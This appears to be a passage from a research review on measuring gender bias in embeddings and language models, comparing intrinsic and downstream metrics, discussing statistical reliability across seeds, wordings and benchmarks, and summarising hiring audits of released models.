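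They repeated the English experiments with 45 versions of each embedding and took the words for WEAT from each downstream test. For WinoBias, they used its stereotypically male and female occupations and the pronouns "he", "him", "she" and "her". For hate speech, they chose words typical of hateful and harmless tweets and of tweets aimed at men and women. The table shows Spearman correlations, which compare rankings instead of raw scores. Each range covers the correlations for gaps in precision, recall and F1 and, for WinoBias, includes both sentence types.

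| Downstream gap | WEAT with matched words | WEAT with the original lists |
|---|---|---|
| WinoBias, word2vec | 0.83 to 0.91 | −0.16 to 0.11 |
| WinoBias, fastText | 0.88 to 0.91 | −0.22 to −0.08 |
| Hate speech by gender, word2vec | −0.11 to 0.33 | −0.15 to −0.03 |
| Hate speech by gender, fastText | −0.14 to 0.21 | −0.25 to 0.24 |

WEAT predicted the WinoBias gap well with matched words, but with the original lists, even the moderate correlation that the 2021 study found for word2vec disappeared.

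The improvement has two possible causes, because Katô and Miyao used the WinoBias words to measure bias and also used them, plus similar words, to make the embeddings more or less biased. In the matched condition they moved "physician" towards or away from "he", measured the distance between the two words, and then tested whether the system linked them. In the other condition they moved words related to careers, mathematics and the arts, which may have changed the occupations in WinoBias very little. Measuring the same 45 embeddings with both sets of words would be a fairer test of the measurement alone.

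Two scores can also correlate strongly without reaching zero together. When WEAT with the matched words was zero, the F1 difference on WinoBias was still about 10 points. A developer who stopped at a WEAT score of zero would have missed this gap.

Matching the words helped little with hate speech. Katô and Miyao suggest that the task is less direct, because a tweet can contain a hateful word without being hate speech, whereas WinoBias tests almost exactly the link between an occupation and a pronoun. They also point out that precision and recall can move in opposite directions. If an embedding links one group with hateful words, the system flags more tweets about that group. It catches more of the real abuse, which raises recall, but also flags more harmless tweets, which lowers precision. F1 combines the two, so it may hardly change.

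This reasoning predicts the sign of each correlation for precision and recall. With the matched words, all eight WEAT correlations, for gender and race and for both algorithms, have the predicted sign, although only one is statistically significant. The eight aren't independent, but they are consistent with a real relationship too weak to be useful.

### Language models and the choice of template

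Modern language models represent a word differently in each sentence, so an intrinsic measure needs some text to put the word in. Researchers often use templates such as "This is the nurse", assuming that the rest of the sentence adds no meaning.

In *Measuring Fairness with Biased Rulers*, Delobelle, Tokpo and colleagues (2021) tested whether templates are neutral. They drew 20 random sets of ten occupations and scored each set for gender bias with several templates. Neutral templates should have ranked the sets in about the same order, but the correlations between them were often weak and sometimes negative. "There is the nurse" and "The nurse is there" contain the same words, yet the scores from those two templates had a slightly negative correlation. The templates agreed better when the researchers used the representation of the occupation word instead of a single representation of the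 whole sentence.

A measure that disagrees with itself can't correlate strongly with anything else. A standard formula gives the approximate limit:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of x × reliability of y)

Reliability is the correlation between two repeats of the same measurement. If the true correlation between an intrinsic and a downstream measure is 0.8 and both have a reliability of 0.5, researchers will observe a correlation of only about 0.4. Some of the low correlations in this literature may therefore come from unreliable measures rather than the lack of a relationship.

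Delobelle and colleagues also fine-tuned five models on the Bias in Bios biographies and compared their gender gaps with several intrinsic scores. One version of WEAT, which uses the representation of the word itself, was strongly related to the gaps, while CrowS-Pairs was related less strongly. With only five models and several measures, one strong correlation could easily arise by chance. The researchers recommend combining that version of WEAT with other measures and also testing the downstream task directly.

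*On the Intrinsic and Extrinsic Fairness Evaluation Metrics for Contextualized Language Representations* (Cao, Pruksachatkun and colleagues, 2022) reports a larger comparison of 19 models, including versions of BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2. The results were also mixed. For gender, the correlations between two intrinsic measures and four downstream ones ranged from −0.28 to 0.54.

The researchers then replaced the pleasant and unpleasant words in one intrinsic measure, CEAT, with toxic and harmless ones. Its correlation with the toxicity of text that the models wrote about women and men rose from 0.21 to 0.91. Its correlations with two tests of toxicity detection rose only to 0.04 and 0.17. CEAT now measured the same kind of bias as all three tests, but only the detection tests required fine-tuning. This suggests that matching the words is not enough if the model changes between the two measurements.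 However, the 0.91 is the highest of many correlations, and the writing test covered only 12 of the models.

### The same measure on another dataset

For fine-tuned classifiers, whether a correlation appears can depend on the text used for the intrinsic measure. Orgad and colleagues measured compression, which indicates how easily a probe can extract gender, on the same biographies used to test the classifiers. They compared it with the sufficiency gap, which reflects whether a predicted occupation is equally trustworthy for women and men. After they retrained the classification layers, the r² between the two measures was 0.567.

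Orgad and Belinkov kept the same classifiers and downstream score but measured compression on WinoBias sentences, and the r² fell to 0.025. The classifiers had been trained on biographies, and how easily a probe could extract gender from short sentences about physicians and secretaries barely predicted their errors on the biographies.

The coreference experiments fit the same pattern. Orgad and colleagues measured both compression and the downstream gap on WinoBias, and the two correlated with an r² of 0.82. CEAT, which they calculated from other text, correlated with the gap with an r² of 0.25. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the dataset, because CEAT and compression also measure different things.

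The 0.567 figure is weak evidence of a general relationship because the classifiers came from only four versions of the training data (original, examples repeated, examples dropped, gendered words deleted), with ten random seeds each. The four group averages alone give an r² of about 0.6, so the correlation mostly reflects differences between the groups. Testing whether the relationship holds in general would require more kinds of debiasing, since more seeds would only make each average more precise.

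### Occupations before and after prompting

Sivakumar and colleagues obtained much higher correlations by comparing occupations within a model. They tested four generative models on WinoBias: Llama 3 8B, Llama 3 70B, Falcon 40B and Mistral 7B. For each of its 40 occupations they calculated

occupation bias = share of "he" sentences in which the model picks the occupation − share of "she" sentences in which it does

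In the intrinsic test, the model's choice was the occupation it gave the higher probability as a continuation of the text. In the downstream test, its choice was the answer it wrote to a multiple-choice question, presented either alone or after a few worked examples. Within each model, the biases of the occupations before and after prompting correlated at 0.94 or more.

This result shows that prompting preserves a model's stereotypes. A model that links carpenters with men and secretaries with women before prompting still does so afterwards. Careful prompting may therefore not make a biased model neutral.

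The result from Sivakumar and colleagues doesn't overturn the earlier findings, for three reasons. They used the same sentences and the same score for the intrinsic and downstream measures, so no mismatch between the two could hide a relationship. Prompting left the models' parameters unchanged, so no further training could add or remove bias. And the earlier studies asked whether a model with a higher intrinsic score also has a larger downstream gap, which a comparison of occupations within one model can't test.

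The matched design didn't guarantee a high correlation, though. In question answering, the same design produced correlations as low as 0.42 for stereotypes about nationality. So the 0.94 correlation at least partly reflects how these models handle gender and occupation.

A high correlation also leaves room for a large reduction. If prompting multiplied every occupation's bias by the same positive number k,

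bias after = k × bias before

then the correlation would be exactly 1, whether k was 0.9 or 0.1. In Llama 3 70B, the average size of the occupation biases fell from 21.96% to 9.88% when the researchers asked the question without examples. This is a relative reduction of 55%, yet the correlation was still 0.94. The order of the occupations stayed almost the same while the differences between them shrank.

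In the reverse case, changing the worked examples for Llama 3 8B moved the average bias between 15% and 31%, while the correlation stayed at 0.90 or above. One debiasing prompt, which first replaced the original terms with neutral placeholders, brought the average bias down to 5.67% with a correlation of 0.69. Another, which stated that all members of certain professions were of the less expected gender, produced a correlation of −0.62 but an average bias of 18.05%. The correlation alone would suggest that the second prompt removed the old stereotypes more thoroughly, although it left over three times as much bias.

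The averages for whole models come closer to the question in the earlier studies:

| Model | Average bias before prompting | With a few examples in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 36.87% | 25.72% |
| Llama 3 70B | 21.96% | 11.18% |
| Falcon 40B | 29.46% | 27.07% |
| Mistral 7B | 34.06% | 29.15% |

Llama 3 70B was the least biased model on both measures. Among the other three, Llama 3 8B was the most biased before prompting and the least biased afterwards. Four models are too few to estimate a correlation across models, but these four show that the ranking can differ between two measures even when the measures correlate almost perfectly across occupations.

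Sivakumar and colleagues also compared Mistral and Falcon with their developers' instruction-tuned versions. The occupations' intrinsic biases in the base and tuned versions correlated at 0.99 for Mistral and 0.98 for Falcon. The average bias fell from 40.87% to 34.06% in Mistral and from 30.93% to 29.46% in Falcon. Instruction tuning therefore made the models somewhat less biased without changing which occupations they associated with which gender. Both scores are intrinsic, so this comparison doesn't show whether intrinsic bias predicts behaviour on a task after fine-tuning.

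### Fine-tuning compared with prompting

In *The Gaps between Pre-train and Downstream Settings in Bias Evaluation and Debiasing*, Kaneko, Bollegala and Baldwin (2024) directly compared the two ways to adapt a model, using eight small models with 61 to 256 million parameters. They fine-tuned each model on question answering, inference or coreference, and separately used in-context learning, which means putting examples of the task in the prompt (16 in this study). They then compared three intrinsic measures with a gender bias test for each task.

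The nine correlations ranged from −0.02 to 0.25 with fine-tuning and from 0.29 to 0.44 with in-context learning. This difference fits the idea that fine-tuning changes what the intrinsic score had measured.

With eight models, however, a correlation must exceed 0.71 to be statistically significant, and none of the 18 does. The nine differences all point the same way, but they are much weaker evidence than nine separate experiments would be, because they come from the same eight models and overlapping measures.

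Even if the correlations are accurate, 0.44 is a weak basis for prediction, since it corresponds to an r² of 0.19. It is also far below the 0.94 that Sivakumar and colleagues found. Neither study changed the models' parameters, so prompting can't explain the difference. The likelier reasons are that Sivakumar and colleagues compared occupations while Kaneko and colleagues compared models, and that only Sivakumar and colleagues used the same items and score for the intrinsic and downstream measures. Kaneko and colleagues warn that it would be risky to release a model without testing it on downstream tasks.

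### When an intrinsic measure is a usable proxy

An intrinsic measure is most useful when it covers the same associations as the task, preferably in the same words or sentences, and when the model will not change before use. A developer who plans to prompt a model to resolve pronouns can learn a good deal from the probabilities the model gives to the same kind of sentences. But a score from CrowS-Pairs or a list of career words is a poor guide to how biased the model will be after fine-tuning on biographies.

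Developers need to check how intrinsic and downstream scores are related for their own task, because no general rule has held so far. To do this, they need to score a reasonable number of model versions on both measures, covering several kinds of debiasing and several random seeds. They can then use the intrinsic score to decide which versions to test fully.

Even then the score can't replace the test. If r is 0.9, the typical error in predicting the downstream score is

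√(1 − 0.9²) = 0.44

times the standard deviation of the downstream scores. This is good enough to separate the best versions from the worst, but not to tell two similar ones apart. It also says nothing about kinds of models or debiasing that were not part of the comparison.

### Why lowering one score may not lower the other

Two scores can correlate across models because both depend on something else, such as how stereotyped the training text was. Suppose that

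intrinsic score = s + u

downstream score = s + v

where s is the strength of the stereotypes that a model has learned, u affects only the intrinsic score and v affects only the task. If s has a variance of 4 across models, u and v each have a variance of 1, and the three are independent, then the correlation is 4/5, or 0.8. A debiasing method that lowers s by 2 points lowers both scores by 2 points. One that lowers u by 2 points improves the intrinsic score just as much and does nothing for the task. The correlation across untreated models gives no hint as to which of these a new method will do.

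A correlation between intrinsic and downstream measures may no longer hold when a developer trains a model to improve its intrinsic score. Training can lower the part of the score that is unrelated to downstream bias as easily as the part that is related, and the score will look equally good either way. The original correlation came from models that nobody had trained to do well on that score.

The word embedding experiments are somewhat better evidence of cause and effect than comparisons of finished models, because the researchers deliberately altered the bias. When Katô and Miyao moved the WinoBias occupations towards or away from gendered words, the downstream gap also changed. That result applies to fixed embeddings and to those ways of moving words. The link may not hold with a different debiasing method or with fine-tuning that updates the whole model.

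Removing a negative association with a group may not benefit that group. In *On the Independence of Association Bias and Empirical Fairness in Language Models*, Cabello, Jørgensen and Søgaard (2023) distinguish between how a model represents words about a group and how well it works for the people in that group. They imagine a country with four regions, in which southerners often use the word "northern" when complaining and northerners never use it at all. A program that labels the mood of a text learns that "northern" is a negative word. If a developer removes this association, the program loses a useful clue and becomes less accurate on texts by southerners, but no more accurate on texts by northerners.

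Removing a stereotype about women from a model helps female users only if the stereotype affected the texts they write or the decisions made about them. Cabello and colleagues tested 13 models, including BERT, ALBERT and RoBERTa. They compared three measures of association between gender and occupation with how well each model predicted the words that women and men chose to complete a sentence, and found no clear relationship. For one pair of measures, the sizes of the scores in their tables correlate at only about 0.05. RoBERTa-base was among the most biased models on one association measure, yet it had the smallest difference between women and men on one of the two prediction scores.

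This measure tests how a model handles text written by women and men, whereas most of the downstream measures above test how it handles text about them. A hiring system could do badly on either measure. To learn whether a debiasing method helps, researchers have to apply it and then measure the results on the task, as in the experiments that reduce bias before task training.

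## Studies of how reliable the measurements are

Even when bias is measured on the downstream task, a gap that narrowed after fine-tuning might not have narrowed with other test items, another random seed or slightly different wording. Several studies have measured how much each of these can change a bias score.

### Sampling error

Take the classifier that recognised 80% of male and 60% of female surgeons before fine-tuning, and 74% and 66% afterwards. Suppose the test contained 100 biographies of each gender. Another 100 would have given slightly different rates. The typical size of that variation is the standard error, which for a rate p measured on n biographies is

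SE = √(p × (1 − p) / n)

This gives 0.040 for the men and 0.049 for the women before fine-tuning. To get the standard error of the gap, the two are squared, added and the root taken:

SE of the gap = √(0.040² + 0.049²) = 0.063

The 95% margin is 1.96 times that, or 0.12, so the true gap could plausibly lie anywhere between 0.08 and 0.32. The gap of 0.08 after fine-tuning has a standard error of 0.065. If the researchers used different biographies for the second test, the margin for the fall is

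1.96 × √(0.063² + 0.065²) = 0.18

The fall was only 0.12, so these results are compatible with no reduction at all.

Using the same biographies both times narrows the margin. A biography that is hard to classify tends to be hard before and after, so an unlucky selection affects both scores and largely cancels out of the difference. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, therefore recommends analysing the change item by item:

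variance of the change = variance before + variance after − 2 × covariance

If fine-tuning changed only 12 answers, with six men newly missed and six women newly recognised, the margin shrinks to 0.07 and the reduction is clear. If 20 answers changed in each group and produced the same totals, the margin is 0.12 and the result is borderline. Readers can calculate the margin only if a paper reports how many answers changed in each direction.

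Scores that average absolute gaps have another problem, because chance can only push them up. With 100 biographies of each gender, a classifier whose true recognition rate is 70% for both would still show an average absolute gap of about 0.05. The right baseline for such a score is the above-zero value that a classifier with no true gap would get on the same number of items.

Ethayarajh (2020) calculated in *Is Your Classifier Actually Biased?* that a test needs 11,903 examples to establish that a system is 5 percentage points more accurate on stereotypical sentences, almost four times as many as the 3,160 in WinoBias. That figure is too high because it assumes the largest possible variance, which would occur only if the system got every sentence wrong. If the system got 30% of the sentences wrong, the same formula would give about 3,600 examples, slightly more than WinoBias has.

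Such formulas also assume that test items are independent, but WinoBias reuses 40 occupations, and many other tests generate their items from a few templates. We learn less about a model from ten sentences about nurses than from ten sentences about ten occupations. On a reading test with several questions per passage, Miller found that the correct standard error was three times the simple one. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that standard errors in typical evaluations of language models are 40% to 60% too small. The true margins of error would then be 1.7 to 2.5 times as wide.

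Generative models add another source of noise because they can answer the same question differently each time. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separated this noise from the noise due to the choice of questions. On a test of 164 programming problems, a difference between two models had to reach about 11 points to be significant when they were treated as if they had answered different questions. Comparing them question by question lowered this threshold to 8 points, and averaging many answers per question as well lowered it to between 2 and 4. Repeating the same test measures only the noise in the answers, because the questions don't change.

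### Random seeds

Training also involves chance, because a model's initial parameters and the order of its training examples depend on a seed, the number that starts a computer's random number generator. In *The MultiBERTs*, Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021) pretrained BERT 25 times on the same text with the same settings, changing only the seed. For each of the 25 models, they then trained five coreference systems, keeping BERT's parameters fixed, and tested them on Winogender. Their bias score was the correlation, across occupations, between Winogender scores and women's share of US employment.

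Accuracy was almost the same for every seed, at about 62.6%, but the bias correlation ranged from 0.1 to 0.7. Training the coreference systems explained only part of that range. The average correlation per BERT model varied by 0.11, about twice as much as it would have if the pretraining seed made no difference. When the researchers trained 25 coreference systems for each of two seeds, the correlations were 0.368 and 0.571.

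They then trained each BERT model for another 50,000 steps on text with randomly swapped gendered pronouns. The average correlation fell by 38%, from 0.423 to 0.261, and accuracy hardly changed. Swapping lowered the correlation for most seeds but not all. The average fall of 0.162 is smaller than the difference of 0.203 between the two seeds above, so a team that compared an untreated model with a treated one from another seed could have found a large reduction or none. Comparing each model with its own treated version avoided this problem, and the reduction was significant (p = 0.001).

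This is also some of the better evidence that debiasing before task training can carry over to a task. The test was easier than most, though, because BERT's parameters stayed fixed during task training, so the bias could not return to them.

Sellam and colleagues also pretrained 25 models on swapped text from the start. These models had an average correlation of 0.192, compared with 0.256 for the shorter treatment. To test this difference, they recalculated it 1,000 times with randomly redrawn seeds and occupations. Redrawing only the seeds gave a p-value of 0.005, and redrawing only the occupations gave 0.053. Redrawing both gave 0.132, so the extra benefit of full pretraining was uncertain. Results from many seeds but few test items can therefore look more certain than they are.

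Studies published since BERT (2018) also find large differences between seeds. *Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (2026) compares six training runs of a speech model that differed only in their seed, and finds that how unequally the model treated demographic groups varied between runs. For Black speakers, the worst-served group, the spread between runs was 2.7 times as wide as the error interval from a single run. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) reports moderate variation in cognitive biases (systematic errors of reasoning) across three fine-tuning seeds, and finds that averaging over seeds gives more stable results.

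Part of the variation may come from the benchmarks. *PolyPythias* (2025), a study of 50 pretraining runs, found large variance in gender bias scores and attributed it more to small or poorly made benchmarks than to real differences between the models. Some effects are much larger than the variation between seeds. In *Reference-Based Bias Detection in LLMs via Relative Representations of Hidden States* (2026), fine-tuning on two different datasets produced average intrinsic bias scores 0.38 apart, while the standard deviation over three seeds was at most 0.024.

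The number of seeds a study needs depends on its claim. A developer who fine-tunes one released model can treat pretraining as fixed and vary only the fine-tuning seed, as Orgad and colleagues did with ten seeds. Showing that a method works on a certain kind of model also requires several pretrained models. If s is the standard deviation of the bias reduction across seeds, the 95% margin for the average reduction is about 2.5 × s with three seeds, a common number in these papers, and 0.7 × s with ten.

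### Wording

Small changes in wording can alter a bias score even when the model stays the same. Seshadri, Pezeshkpour and Singh (2022), in *Quantifying Social Biases Using Templates is Unreliable*, fine-tuned RoBERTa to judge whether a sentence is positive or negative and tested it with seven templates about people's emotions. They wrote 40 rewordings with much the same meaning, such as changing "The situation makes her feel sad" to "She is feeling sad due to the situation". Thirteen of them changed the result of the test for gender bias. Nine made a significant preference for men insignificant, three did the opposite, and one reversed the preference. Some of these changes may be small, since a slight shift can move a score across the significance threshold if it was already close.

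The differences were much larger on a test of word probabilities. With sentences of the form "[person] is [trait]", RoBERTa linked 22% of positive traits more strongly with men than with women. Changing "is" to "was" raised this to 67%, and "can be described as" lowered it to 6%.

Wording can also change which model looks more biased. In *The Tail Wagging the Dog*, Selvam, Dev and colleagues (2022) added harmless clauses and adjectives to Winogender sentences or replaced words with synonyms. A system based on SpanBERT seemed less biased than the smallest version of UnifiedQA on the original sentences, but more biased when they added an adjective before the occupation.

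The problem persists in newer models. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) tested Gemma 3 12B, a 2025 model, on a hiring task with three sets of generated wordings. The model accepted women more often in all three, by 2.0, 2.0 and 0.2 percentage points, so the size of the measured bias differed by up to a factor of ten.

A before-and-after comparison is less affected by the wording of the test than a single score is, because both tests use the same wording, but it can still mislead if fine-tuning has an effect only on that wording.

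### Hints that gender is being tested

Gao and Kreiss (2025), in *Measuring Bias or Measuring the Task*, investigated whether a prompt that looks like a bias test changes the result. They gave six open models, mostly from 2024, descriptions such as "a moustache" or "long hair" and measured which pronouns the models considered most likely. Some prompts mentioned gender and some did not, and some were worded as instructions. One neutral prompt began "The word that immediately comes to mind when I hear", and its counterpart replaced "word" with "gendered pronoun". The researchers calculated

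shift = ½ × (|change in share of "he"| + |change in share of "she"| + |change in share of "they"|)

which is 0 if the shares stay the same and 1 if they change completely. For most models the average was about 0.5, and mentioning gender generally had a larger effect than adding instructions. Llama 3.1 8B was much less sensitive to the mention of gender than the others. In all the models, the test-like prompts made "they" more likely and "he" less likely, while the effect on "she" varied.

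The researchers also added references to gender to two existing benchmarks, which shifted the bias scores and sometimes reversed them. Training text about gender bias may contain more neutral language, which the models reproduce in similar contexts. The researchers don't claim that the models recognise a test. Some of the shift may also be reasonable, because asking for a gendered pronoun is a different question from asking for a word.

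A fine-tuned model may learn to use neutral language only when a prompt resembles a bias test. A benchmark would then show a reduction in bias that users never see in ordinary requests. Gao and Kreiss recommend testing many different prompts and reporting the range of results.

### One candidate or two

Marcuzzi, Ning and colleagues (2026), in *To Compare, or Not to Compare*, looked at the form of the question. In one condition the model considered a single person, as in "Should the school hire Mary?", and answered yes or no. In the other it chose between Mary and James. The prompts didn't contain enough information to justify a preference, and the researchers presented each pair in both orders. Their score was

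parity gap = preference for one group − preference for the other

Llama 3.1 70B, a 2024 model, showed almost no gap when asked about women and men separately in a set of favourable scenarios. When it had to choose between a woman and a man, the gap was 0.77, so it picked the woman about 88% of the time. Most of the ten main models also showed larger gaps when they had to choose, though Qwen3 30B had a gap of only 0.04 in the same scenarios. Results from the two question forms did not differ significantly when the text contained enough information for a correct answer.

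A small preference is enough to produce this pattern. A model that rates Mary at 0.81 and James at 0.80 accepts both if the threshold is 0.50, but picks Mary every time if it must choose one. Comparing candidates directly therefore reveals preferences that separate questions hide, but it can make a tiny preference look strong. Separate questions are more relevant to systems that check applicants against a minimum standard, and direct comparisons are more relevant to systems that rank them.

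Asking models to reason step by step widened the gaps in comparisons and had little effect on most separate questions. It also made results more consistent across 54 versions of the prompt, so stable scores don't guarantee low bias.

Neutral options can also hide a preference. On ambiguous BBQ questions about gender, Qwen3.6 35B, a 2026 model, chose the neutral answer 95% of the time when it was available. When it wasn't, the model gave the stereotypical answer about 67% of the time. In Marcuzzi and colleagues' BBQ results, offering a neutral option also shrank the gap between stereotypical and anti-stereotypical answers among the non-neutral ones. It shrank by at least 5 points for nine of the ten models, although most models gave few non-neutral answers when they had the neutral option. These results don't support the paper's conclusion that a neutral option barely changes the preferences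 among a model's remaining answers.

### Ten tests on the same ten models

If question form matters this much, benchmarks may disagree about which model is more biased. In *Bias Audits Detect Bias but Disagree on Ranking*, Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026) gave ten downstream tests of occupational gender bias to the same ten models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek V3.2. Several of these models now have newer versions. The 268 test items covered 40 occupations, and each model answered every item three times at a temperature of 0, which makes its answers nearly identical each time.

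The researchers converted the results to a common scale on which positive scores favour men or fit the stereotype and negative scores favour women. The table shows the eight tests that distinguished between the models. "Same sign" is how often a score stayed positive or stayed negative when the researchers redrew the test items at random. "Reliability" is the estimated agreement between the test and a version of it with new items.

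| Test | Task | Average size | Average direction | Same sign | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marked Personas | Describe a person | 0.57 | +0.57 | 100% | 0.39 |
| Hiring | Choose between equal candidates | 0.39 | −0.37 | 100% | 0.56 |
| BiasLab | Agree or disagree with mirrored statements | 0.38 | −0.38 | 95% | 0.11 |
| WinoBias | Resolve a pronoun | 0.27 | +0.27 | 98% | 0.57 |
| OpinionQA | Answer a workplace survey | 0.19 | +0.19 | 100% | 0.04 |
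| Reference Letters | Write a reference | 0.14 | −0.04 | 52% | None |
| BOLD | Continue a text | 0.06 | −0.04 | 90% | None |
| Discrim-Eval | Make yes-or-no decisions | 0.04 | 0.00 | 51% | None |

Guey and colleagues report that all eight tests detected bias, because the 95% interval for the average size of the bias excluded zero. This criterion is weak because the average uses absolute values, which can't be negative, so even random variation would produce an interval above zero. The direction of the bias is better evidence. In five tests, the bias had a stable direction and was clearly different from zero, while Reference Letters and Discrim-Eval had no consistent direction and BOLD's score was tiny.

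The other two tests, BBQ and BiasAsker, were saturated, meaning almost every model scored close to the floor. All ten models had BBQ scores between −0.01 and 0.01 because they nearly always gave the neutral answer. BiasAsker asks models to compare groups, and the typical model answered "equal" 98% of the time, though Gemini 3 Flash did so only 45% of the time. The BBQ scores are already so close to zero that a developer who fine-tunes one of these models can't show a meaningful reduction on that test.

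### No agreement on the ranking

To compare the rankings, Guey and colleagues used Kendall's W, which is 1 if all tests rank the models in the same order and close to 0 if they don't agree at all. For m tests and n models,

W = 12 × S / (m² × (n³ − n))

where S is the sum of the squared differences between each model's total rank and the average total. With eight tests, random rankings give a W of about 0.12 on average. The observed value was 0.07 (p = 0.83), so agreement was no better than chance. Mistral Large, for example, had the highest bias score of all on WinoBias, 0.83, and a score of exactly 0 on the hiring test.

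The tests may disagree because they are too noisy to rank models this similar, or because they measure different things. As a control, Guey and colleagues added six older or smaller models, including GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3.2 3B, to widen the differences between models. Reliability rose from 0.39 to 0.71 for Marked Personas and from 0.11 to 0.22 for BiasLab, but agreement between tests remained low. W was 0.13 for all 16 models and 0.11 for the six added models alone, and neither value was significant. They consider this evidence that the tests measure different things.

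The control is incomplete because the researchers didn't run the two most reliable tests, WinoBias and the hiring test, on the weaker models. BiasLab and OpinionQA also remained unreliable (0.22 and 0.13), so noise could still explain much of the disagreement.

Differences in the direction of bias support their interpretation more strongly. When models had to choose between a man and a woman with equal qualifications, they tended to favour women. When they described people freely or resolved pronouns, they tended to follow the stereotype. Random noise would not produce such consistently opposite results. The exact dividing line between the two groups of tasks is less certain, since OpinionQA also forces a choice but its results leaned the other way.

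The same pattern appeared for social class. Models chose the working-class candidate in 273 of 278 hiring decisions, while their free descriptions remained mildly stereotyped. The tests again disagreed on the ranking. For age, the tests agreed somewhat more than chance (W = 0.32, p = 0.012), but the agreement was no longer significant after the researchers excluded nearly saturated tests.

Each test in the study had only 12 to 40 items, and the main ranking covered nine models because Claude Sonnet 4 refused to make any hiring choices. With so few models, the study can rule out strong agreement but not weak agreement. The researchers also rebuilt all ten tests and did not check them against published results. They had created both of the tests that favoured women, BiasLab in earlier work and the hiring test for this study.

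They estimated how many items each test would need to reach a reliability of 0.8:

items needed = current items × 0.8 × (1 − r) / (r × 0.2)

where r is the current reliability. This gives about 38 items for the hiring test, 248 for Marked Personas and 1,000 for BiasLab, although the estimates of r are themselves very uncertain.

Fine-tuning studies may still be able to detect a reduction in bias despite these results, because detecting a large change in one model is easier than ranking different models. But the results do show why one test isn't enough. If fine-tuning makes a model mention women more often in every context, its free descriptions may become less stereotyped while its hiring choices, which already favour women, become more unequal. Whether the change counts as a success would then depend on the test.

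### What a credible claim must report

A paper that claims to have reduced gender bias should report at least the following:

- **The rates behind the score:** results for women and men separately, before and after, with the number of test items and of distinct occupations or templates.
- **A margin for the fall:** a 95% interval for the change itself, calculated on the same items before and after and adjusted for items that share a template.
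- **Repeated training:** results for each of several seeds, including a control model with the same amount of fine-tuning but no debiasing. A general claim about a method also needs several pretrained models.
- **Other wordings:** the range of results over different prompts, including ordinary requests that don't mention gender.
- **Other formats:** separate judgements, direct comparisons and free text, where the model's intended use includes them.
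- **Missing answers:** the shares of neutral answers, refusals and unusable responses, reported next to the bias score. Guey and colleagues suggest counting refusals as a separate outcome.
- **Room to improve:** a starting score far enough from the floor for a reduction to exceed the margin of error.
- **A null test:** a comparison of two sets of answers from the same unchanged model, which should show no reduction. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* includes such a test.

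Showing that no meaningful bias remains takes even more data. Researchers have to decide in advance how large a gap is acceptable and show that the whole confidence interval lies within that limit. If the limit is 0.02 and the classifier recognises about 70% of the biographies for each gender, they need about 4,000 biographies each of women and men, even if the measured gap is exactly zero.

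## Audits of released models in hiring and other uses

Most people use released chat models, which developers have already fine-tuned. Outside researchers rarely have an earlier version for comparison, but they can audit the released model by giving it a realistic task and checking whether it treats women and men alike.

### Identical applications with different names

A paired-application audit gives a model job applications that differ only in the candidate's name. For yes-or-no decisions, the usual score is the callback gap, which is the share of pairs in which only the man gets a yes minus the share in which only the woman does. A positive gap means the model favours men.

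In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) modelled their audit on a field experiment that sent about 83,000 applications to large US employers. They invented candidates for about 6,000 real entry-level job postings and told each of 13 models to act as a hiring manager and answer "yes" or "no" to whether the candidate should advance to a phone interview. They built 24,024 sets of applications, each with a man and a woman with distinctively Black names and a man and a woman with distinctively White names, so each model judged 48,048 man-woman pairs.

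GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, answered yes for only the man in 1,750 pairs and for only the woman in 827, a gap of 923/48,048, or 1.92 percentage points, in favour of men. Of the twelve models from 2024 or later, ten favoured women, by between 0.18 points (Gemma 4 31B) and 5.80 points (Claude 3 Haiku, from 2024). Gemma 4 31B's gap was no longer significant after a correction for testing many models. The other two, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5.4-mini, had no significant gap.

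Gao and colleagues interpret these results as a bias reversal between model generations. The evidence is much stronger for newer models than for older ones, because GPT-3.5-turbo was the only model tested from before 2024. Other audits also disagree about that model. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues, 2026) cites JobFair, a 2024 audit in which GPT-3.5 was biased against men in every industry tested, and an audit of 22 models and 70 professions in which nearly all the models favoured women.

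The prompt may explain some of the disagreement. Gao and colleagues used a single prompt that allowed only a one-word answer, and they turned off step-by-step reasoning in the GPT-5 models. Rewording a hiring prompt can change a gap severalfold, so a difference of a few tenths of a point between two models means little.

### Higher scores for women, higher pay for men

Hoffstedde and colleagues tested whether models also favour women in Japan, where women hold only about 11% of managerial positions. They had Claude Sonnet 4.6 convert 60 anonymised American résumés into the standard Japanese format. Each résumé appeared under twelve male and twelve female names and was used to apply for two jobs, either finance manager and secretary or doctor and nurse. Five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4o, then scored the candidates from 1 to 10 in Japanese.

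Women's overall scores were 0.16 points higher on average. All five models scored women higher, although the difference for Llama 3.3 70B was not significant. The résumés still described American careers, so the study is better evidence about Japanese names and prompts than about real Japanese applicants.

A model can rate women more highly than men and still suggest paying them less. In *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo (2026) asked models how qualified each candidate was, whether to hire them and how much to pay them. The work comes from a 2024 thesis and covers GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and other models that developers have since replaced. Across all the models, women were 14% more likely to be hired than men with the same résumé, and their qualifications were generally rated higher, but most of the models offered them lower pay. The largest gap was in consulting,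 where one model offered women 89 cents for every dollar it offered men, though that model's gap across all industries was under 3 cents.

Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues found a similar pay gap in November 2026 (*Before a Human Reads the Name*), again with models that are no longer current. They made male and female versions of 2,484 résumés and asked five models to estimate a salary for each, once in the role of an ordinary recruiter and once in the role of a senior HR expert with fairness training. In all ten combinations of model and role, the average estimate was 0.98% to 2.82% higher for the male versions.

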